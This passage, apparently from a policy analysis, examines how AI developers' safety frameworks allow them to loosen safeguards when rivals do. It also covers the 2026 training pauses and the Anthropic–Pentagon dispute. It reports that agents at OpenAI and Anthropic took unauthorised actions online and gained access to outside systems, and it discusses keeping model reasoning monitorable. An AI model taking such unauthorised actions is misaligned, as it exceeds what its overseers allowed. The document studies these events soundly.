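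Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In that passage, it did not explain how it would decide that they had not, commit to announcing a change, or set a minimum it would keep regardless. Meta's framework of the same month made rivals' models relevant to its highest risk category. A model reached that category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so an equally dangerous model from a rival could keep Meta's own out of it.

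OpenAI is now replacing its framework. In OpenAI (2026), a May document on how it complies with new laws, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August it said the framework no longer fitted its models and that it was rewriting it. OpenAI had expected, in the 2025 text, to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest category of danger. But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and linked to the 2025 framework as the one in use. For rivals, it will matter most whether the new framework still requires OpenAI to announce changes and to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the careless developer.

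### How one cut spreads

Suppose firms A, B and C have safeguards of 10, 8 and 6 on some scale. Each firm's policy lets it drop to the level of its least careful rival but doesn't require it to rise when rivals improve. A and B may both drop to 6, because C is the least careful rival of each. C may not drop, because neither of its rivals starts below 8. If A and B do drop, the average falls from 8 to 6, although no firm has broken its policy and C hasn't changed its safeguards.

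Now suppose C cuts its safeguards to 4 to save money. A and B may then do the same. If C later regrets the cut and returns to 6, A and B can both stay at 4, because each is now the other's least careful rival. C can then go back to 4 as well, so a cut that C reversed can still leave all three at 4.

Mistakes about rivals can have the same effect. If all three firms are at 4 and each wrongly believes its rivals are at 3, all may drop to 3. If they keep underestimating one another by a point, they can fall to zero without any firm having chosen to go first. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously guards against this.

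A floor limits how far safeguards can fall, but the type of floor matters. The next table shows the safeguards of A, B and C, in that order, if A and B always lower theirs as far as they are allowed.

| Rule for A and B | At the start | After A and B use the clause | After C cuts to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the least careful rival | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Stay at least 1 point above that rival | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 7, 6 | 5, 5, 4 |
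| Never fall below 7 | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 7, 6 | 7, 7, 4 |

OpenAI's floor is like the second rule. It stops firms from lowering one another's safeguards in turn, but it still drops whenever an outsider such as C makes a new cut. Anthropic's promise to keep ASL-3 protections is more like the third rule, and C's cuts don't lower it. But a fixed floor can become too low as models grow more dangerous. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 deployment rules mainly to guard against chemical and biological attacks by people with fairly modest resources.

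A duty to announce cuts in safeguards discourages them by making them embarrassing. Suppose a firm saves 1 for each point of safeguards it drops, but loses 5 in customers, staff and political goodwill when it announces a cut. A would save 4 by dropping from 10 to 6, and B would save 2 by dropping from 8 to 6, so neither does. If C then falls to 4, A could save 6 by matching it and would announce a cut, but B would save only 4 and would not. If A's announcement made the next one less embarrassing, so that B would lose only 3, B would follow. A duty to announce is therefore good at stopping small cuts, but less reliable after a rival makes a large one.

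No such scale exists in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can have very different ideas of good risk mitigation, so two companies could each sincerely believe the other was the careless one. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove that its safeguards were stronger than a rival's if the rival kept its safeguards secret.

### Did Anthropic abandon its promise or make it honest?

The most serious complaint about the 2026 rewrite is that it makes it easier for Anthropic to release a model it considers too dangerous. Williams and Freund point out that breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a Risk Report that admits the risk is unacceptable but justifies the release would attract less attention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, since companies rarely give up money to make a point.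 And other developers might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some readers, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might if rivals did not make similar commitments. He also granted that it had been easy to think otherwise. Critics reply that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting people who thought the promise was binding, which seems fair because it advertised the promise much more prominently than the exception.

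Anthropic did the extensive work that ASL-3 required, so it is not quite accurate to say that it gave up the promise as soon as keeping it took effort. But it dropped the promise before the more demanding levels took effect, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would. If they were right, rewriting the policy removed less protection than critics fear.

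The claim that safety policies are in a downward ratchet requires evidence that one company's weaker promise led others to weaken theirs. The dates support this a little. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its condition four months later, and OpenAI followed two months after that. The companies may have copied one another, but they could also have had the same idea independently because they were worried about the same competition. All of these clauses predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so none can be a response to it.

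Defenders of competitor clauses can point to repeated games, in which the threat of retaliation keeps rivals from defecting. A firm that promised to hold back whatever its rivals did would give up that threat. On this view, a competitor clause puts reciprocity in writing and is more believable than a promise to pause while others race ahead.

This defence suits Anthropic's old policy better than its new one. Reciprocity starts with cooperation, as the old policy did, but under the new one Anthropic mostly waits for others to go first. If three evenly matched developers all adopted Appendix A, each could wait for strong evidence about the other two, and none would ever have to delay. The third promise, to adopt better safeguards, partly avoids this problem because one competitor's improvement is enough to trigger it.

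To deter defection, retaliation also has to hurt the firm that defected. Conditional promises about pace can do this, because a developer that speeds up in response to a rival takes away some of the rival's lead. Removing safeguards against biological weapons, however, would hurt the public far more than it would hurt a competitor. The better argument for loosening those safeguards is that they achieve little once a criminal can use someone else's model, which is why OpenAI's condition about overall risk is important.

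Anthropic's case rests less on reciprocity than on the claim that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful companies. Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on who builds AI and how. Suppose three evenly matched developers race to build a very powerful model, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one finishes first and 20% if either of the others does. The overall chance is about 17% with all three racing, and it rises to 20% if the careful one drops out.

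That calculation assumes that the careful firm's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If a third competitor leads everyone to cut corners, and this raises every firm's risk by more than a fifth, pausing is safer. Gan found that one of three equally careless labs could reduce the danger by slowing alone, which is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its safeguards are much better than its rivals' and its participation adds little to the speed of the race. Outsiders can't easily check the first condition, and the second is hard for a company that has held the top score among public models to claim.

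Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to a cautiously positive view of it. They considered three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it but using the exception when it became inconvenient, or dropping it and explaining why. They preferred the third because the second would tempt Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind every developer. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

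## Did rivals follow when developers slowed their own training in 2026?

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some of their own training more than once, although no law or joint agreement required it. Around the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that February, its chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, Semafor reported. The slowdowns are the best available evidence on whether one developer's restraint leads rivals to do the same.

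The slowdowns affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks in artificial environments and learns from its scores.

| Start in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, other research and product work | Two weeks |
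| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Other training | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Existing products | Until OpenAI was "confident" of its safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and existing products | At least six weeks |

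### From Anthropic's June proposal to the open letter

Anthropic did not slow down when it first proposed a way for developers to do so. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. Its research arm argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause, Tom's Hardware reported. Fudan University described the proposed pause as conditional and collective. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together, and others would have to be able to verify it. Under those terms, if one large developer refused to join, none of the others would have to pause.

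In late July, employees of several developers petitioned Washington in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures within about a day, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wanted help developing the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who thought a slowdown was premature could also sign.

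An early count of the letter's signers found 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of its employees listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the employee totals include people in other jobs. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but thezvi found xAI conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point".

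*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the training halts. This is unlikely for OpenAI's first halt, because the day after the letter appeared, thezvi cited a recent podcast in which Altman had said that OpenAI had stopped some of its work. The letter may still have encouraged OpenAI to publicise the halt and to describe it as "pacing".

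### OpenAI stopped, and Anthropic said it didn't need to

OpenAI's halts in July and September both followed incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the two-week July halt. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

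OpenAI had another reason to hold back its largest run. In early August it found that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Its safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The published policy therefore seems to have had some effect, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried to use its competitor clause to avoid the pause. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August under new security requirements, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

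Outsiders could confirm little of this. They could see that OpenAI had not released Astra, and a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's own statements about which training runs had stopped. Forlini adds that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident, which made it difficult to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate.

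Anthropic publicly took the opposite position. On 14 August it published a 186-page risk report and argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2. An analyst quoted in the article thought Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it didn't commit to a pause.

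Anthropic had also paused some training, so the contrast between the companies was smaller than it looked. It disclosed the pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, it had stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments and suspended hacking tests of unreleased models. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

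The dates suggest that part of this pause was under way when Anthropic published its risk report. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a company can stop using some training environments without halting work on a whole model. Anthropic said it paused to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

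One developer had not publicised its pause, so OpenAI did not know about it and could not reciprocate. Economists who study collusion usually worry about the opposite problem, secret cheating.

Anthropic also revealed that in April it had frozen all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them and fixed those before using them again. Over the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. All this began three months before OpenAI's first halt, so it can't have been a response to one.

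### Agreement in September, and another halt

The companies' public positions moved closer together in September. On the 9th, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard. Lehane also offered to develop common standards with other developers, with or without government support.

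Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. According to Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, he proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek cooperation from authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

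Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Anthropic could let evaluators in on its own, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

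OpenAI halted the training of its latest models on 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. But hours before the halt, it had disclosed that it was reviewing further incidents involving its agents (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and those incidents are a much more likely cause than the essay. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge, and it expected to have to pause again. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

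### How much did Anthropic's six weeks achieve?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He wrote that no incident prompted the decision. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

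Anthropic took three other measures at about the same time. One was to move more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They made up about 2% of the people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July, but presumably a larger share of those who make its models more capable.

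Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could cost it sales, but it does less to slow development, because its staff can still use unreleased models for research.

The remaining measure is an experiment in delaying that kind of internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human involvement. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

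Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial". He argued that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a model that arrived six weeks late would halve that lead.

Lifland's median estimate for the AI Futures Project is that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its researchers can presumably find better methods and apply them when the run begins, which recovers most of the lost time.

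The two views are compatible in the short run, since Anthropic's next model could arrive six weeks late while the long-term path of AI hardly changes. But if Anthropic soon recovers most of the lost time, it also gives up little in the long run. However, the estimate of two to three days for the delayed run excludes the transfer of more than 100 staff, which could slow Anthropic for longer.

The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week delay, because it applies again to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if developers kept it up while AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and the longer estimates generously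 assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

Whether any of these delays is long enough depends on how much safety work remains. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after OpenAI's August announcement that pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is far too short. A six-week delay could be useful if Amodei is right, but it would be negligible if the work takes many years, as Lifland thinks.

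Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the slowdown were a sham, somebody at the company would probably expose it. The outside evaluators now working there could give better evidence if Anthropic lets them see its training plans and publish what they find.

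### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

OpenAI's July disclosure influenced Anthropic mainly by giving it information. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted the investigation that found unauthorised access by its own models, and also showed that it should isolate its tests better. It then paused its higher-risk training. A company has a reason to stop when a rival's accident shows that it may have the same weakness, whatever the rival does next.

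The way the companies resumed training also suggests that they were not responding to each other's restraint. Each made restarting depend on its own safeguards. In August, four days after Anthropic argued that it had no need to pause, OpenAI announced that its large run was still on hold. If OpenAI's restraint had depended on Anthropic's, that would have been a good time to restart. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August, and OpenAI announced the next day that it had restarted its run. Each company would likely have stopped and resumed at about the same time whatever the other did, so these halts were probably not a norm.

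There is also no clear evidence that a developer sped up to take advantage of a rival's halt. The outside finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier covers too long a period to show a reaction to a two-week pause. In Gan's baseline model, too, rivals don't respond when one lab slows down slightly.

The closest thing to a direct reply came on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It appeared hours after Amodei's essay, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). They argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes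 this as a proposal for AI companies to agree on such limits.

OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay that day. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed Altman's essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but Altman did say the limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. By early December, OpenAI had only had a few days to respond with its own slowdown.

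Google, Meta and xAI appear to have done less. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, Nolan called the company only the second leading developer to reveal one, and none of the three appears to have announced a training halt since. Employees at Google and Meta signed the open letter, Musk backed Amodei's call, and all three companies signed the White House accord. They may have paused some work without announcing it, as Anthropic did in the summer, but an unannounced pause gives rivals no reason to hold back.

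Security incidents explain many of the halts, but not why only some developers apparently stopped. Every major AI developer reported incidents in the summer, according to Axios, yet only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have stopped training. Meta, for example, disclosed an incident in early August and blamed an outside testing company's mistake, according to a news report that Rep. Lieu's office reproduced in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

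Pressure from employees may explain part of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most signers in the early count, and several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, which could have made them more eager to reassure investors about safety but also gave them a reason not to fall behind. Nolan thought they were competing to appear the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

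The prospect of new laws is a better explanation for Anthropic's November delay, since no incident prompted it. Lawmakers had been promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill since the summer, and control of Congress was due to change in January. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he was proposing. A company that expects legal limits loses less by adopting them early, and its example may influence what lawmakers write. But it could also be tempted to train as much as possible before the limits arrive.

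Imitation may also have played some part. By November OpenAI had halted training twice, which could have made a delay easier for Anthropic to defend to its staff and investors. The public record isn't enough to separate this effect from those of public opinion and expected law, because all three encouraged delay by then.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's halts were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A developer could pursue that by announcing that it would extend a halt if its rivals joined and end it if they didn't, and by letting them check that it kept its word. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made such an offer, perhaps partly because of doubts about whether competitors may lawfully agree to pause together.

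## What causes a developer to defect?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their training in 2026, and neither made its slowdown conditional on the other's. Developers have also loosened safety practices that rivals still followed. Companies rarely admit to lowering a standard to make money, so outsiders have to infer the cause mainly from what happened before and after the change.

| Possible cause | What outsiders would expect to see |
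|---|---|
| Falling behind | The company loosens its practice soon after a rival overtakes it |
| A breach nobody can see | The public learns of it late, from a leak or the company's own disclosure |
| A large immediate gain | The change comes just before a big contract or launch |
| Entry by an outsider | Several established companies react soon after a newcomer's release |
| Vague terms | The company says it complied, and outside readers disagree |
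| Pressure from investors | The change comes near a funding round or stock listing and protects revenue |
| Pressure from government | An official makes a demand or threat first |
| A sincere change of mind about the risk | The company publishes new evidence and keeps its new position even if rivals are stricter |

The theoretical models discussed earlier explain why secrecy, a large immediate gain and new entrants all encourage defection. There is less evidence that falling behind does too, since the simulated race with human players gave only weak support for it. Real developers usually fall behind because a competitor has just released a better AI model, so several of these conditions tend to appear together.

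### The DeepSeek shock

A week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It is hard to tell whether it did, because OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, about when it had said in December that it would. Its promise that March to publish a model's weights was more clearly a response to DeepSeek. Amodei instead argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would slow DeepSeek without requiring Anthropic to loosen its own safety practices.

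Google abandoned one of its commitments in the same period. After staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, Google had published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. DeepSeek's success made that explanation timely, but Google had been winning Pentagon business since at least 2022 and had its own reasons to drop the pledge.

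### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The report's eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the new pace "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

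OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. A spokesperson later pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. Automation could shorten a test without weakening it, and a model that improves only slightly on one already tested may need less work. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the people who spoke to the newspaper also described less thorough tests with fewer resources, which efficiency doesn't explain.

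Press accounts blamed competition but named different competitors. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) singled out DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models, while City AM named Google, Meta and xAI. Secrecy probably contributed as well. No developer had promised a minimum number of weeks of testing, and rivals could not see how long OpenAI's tests took until someone disclosed it.

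Within a week of the report, OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and added the competitor clause to its framework. Three changes in the same direction suggest a general push for speed more than separate judgements about risk. OpenAI may instead have sincerely become less worried, but then it would probably have published the evidence that reassured it.

### Vague terms and invisible breaches

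A vague promise lets a company loosen its safety practices without admitting a breach. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases found by the watchdog group The Midas Project.

xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

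In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" category for hacking under its framework. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, one of them a former OpenAI employee, found the wording clear.

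In the same month Google upgraded Gemini's "Deep Think" mode. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the upgraded mode had already been running on that model.

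Vague wording gives a company an excuse to defect, but it doesn't explain why the company would want to. All three companies chose the reading that let them release, which suggests they wanted to launch sooner. But a watchdog looks for such cases, and would be less likely to record one where a company read an unclear rule strictly against itself.

Some norms are clear, but outsiders can't check whether developers follow them. One is that developers shouldn't reward or punish the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because doing so might teach the model to hide its intentions. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a joint paper urging developers to keep this reasoning useful for monitoring, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error, which nobody outside the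 company could have discovered, had given its scoring system access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Early in 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction that its main rival said it shared. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

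Amodei (2026) explained both restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first barred mass domestic surveillance. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second barred fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable to control such weapons, though he did not oppose them in principle.

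Defence officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. They objected to a private company deciding how the military could use AI, and thought arguing over individual cases was unworkable. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

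The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The later formal notice was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

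Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about the punishment. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

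### What its rivals accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" before Hegseth met Amodei, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. There is no sign that it had ever shared Anthropic's red lines, so it did not defect from them. But it gave the Pentagon another supplier for classified work, where Claude had been the only model available.

OpenAI is a harder case. In a memo on the evening of 26 February, Altman told his staff that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. He also said that he still wanted a deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He announced one the next day, hours after the government had cut Anthropic off, and Google followed with its own deal in April.

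| | Permitted use | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position | Lawful uses with two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons | None after deployment |
| OpenAI's deal | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data (added on 2 March) | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and has cleared staff involved |
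| Google's deal | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" it without appropriate human oversight | The same wording | The government can request changes to safety filters |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that these terms protect the red lines better than Anthropic's contract did. The argument has some merit on enforcement, because Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual and the California court found that the company could not see how the department used Claude. OpenAI also says that its cloud-only system could not power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the device.

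The OpenAI contract's wording is weaker on weapons because it forbids only what law or policy already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits. Outsiders cannot check how well any of this works, as The Intercept (2026) complained. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI says its remedy would be to end the contract. Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI added the stronger language on surveillance within days.

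Google's terms are looser still. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to include guarantees against some kinds of domestic surveillance and Google's did not. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that Google defended the deal by saying it was part of "a broad consortium" of companies serving national security. Before the deal, in February, Google had left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

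### Employees tried to hold the line

Staff at OpenAI and Google recognised this as a coordination problem. Before the February deadline, more than 360 of them signed a letter asking their companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*.

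The letter eventually gathered nearly 900 signatures. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal.

Google's employees had less influence than in 2018, when their protests helped end the company's work on Project Maven. More than 580 of them signed a new letter against classified work the day before Google confirmed its agreement. A former employee told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had closed many internal channels they once used to organise.

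### Why the line did not hold

In a repeated game, players usually punish whoever defects, but here the government punished the firm that kept the norm. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer whose rival keeps the norm gets a payoff only 1 higher by keeping it too. If the government imposes a penalty of more than 1 on any developer that keeps the norm, defecting gives a higher payoff even to a developer that fully trusts its rival. In that case, knowing where the others stand is not enough to prevent defection, contrary to the employees' letter.

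A joint refusal might have made the threat harder to carry out, because officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult and did not see xAI's Grok as a full substitute. But OpenAI and Google would have had to trust each other within a few days, even though each stood to win the business if the other refused. An official also acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for talks with its three rivals, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

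OpenAI says instead that it signed to support the military and calm the dispute. It also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the label on Anthropic. These positions are some evidence against pure opportunism, though OpenAI risked little by taking them once it had the contract. The fairest reading is that OpenAI kept part of the norm and gave up Anthropic's central demand, an explicit exception to lawful use.

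Fear of punishment probably explains less of Google's decision. By April Google could see that Anthropic had survived and even gained customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* noted that Claude had risen to the top of Apple's download charts after the refusal. Google had also dropped its pledge a year earlier. The appeals court's ruling has since made a refusal riskier for everyone. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

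### Do investors push developers to defect?

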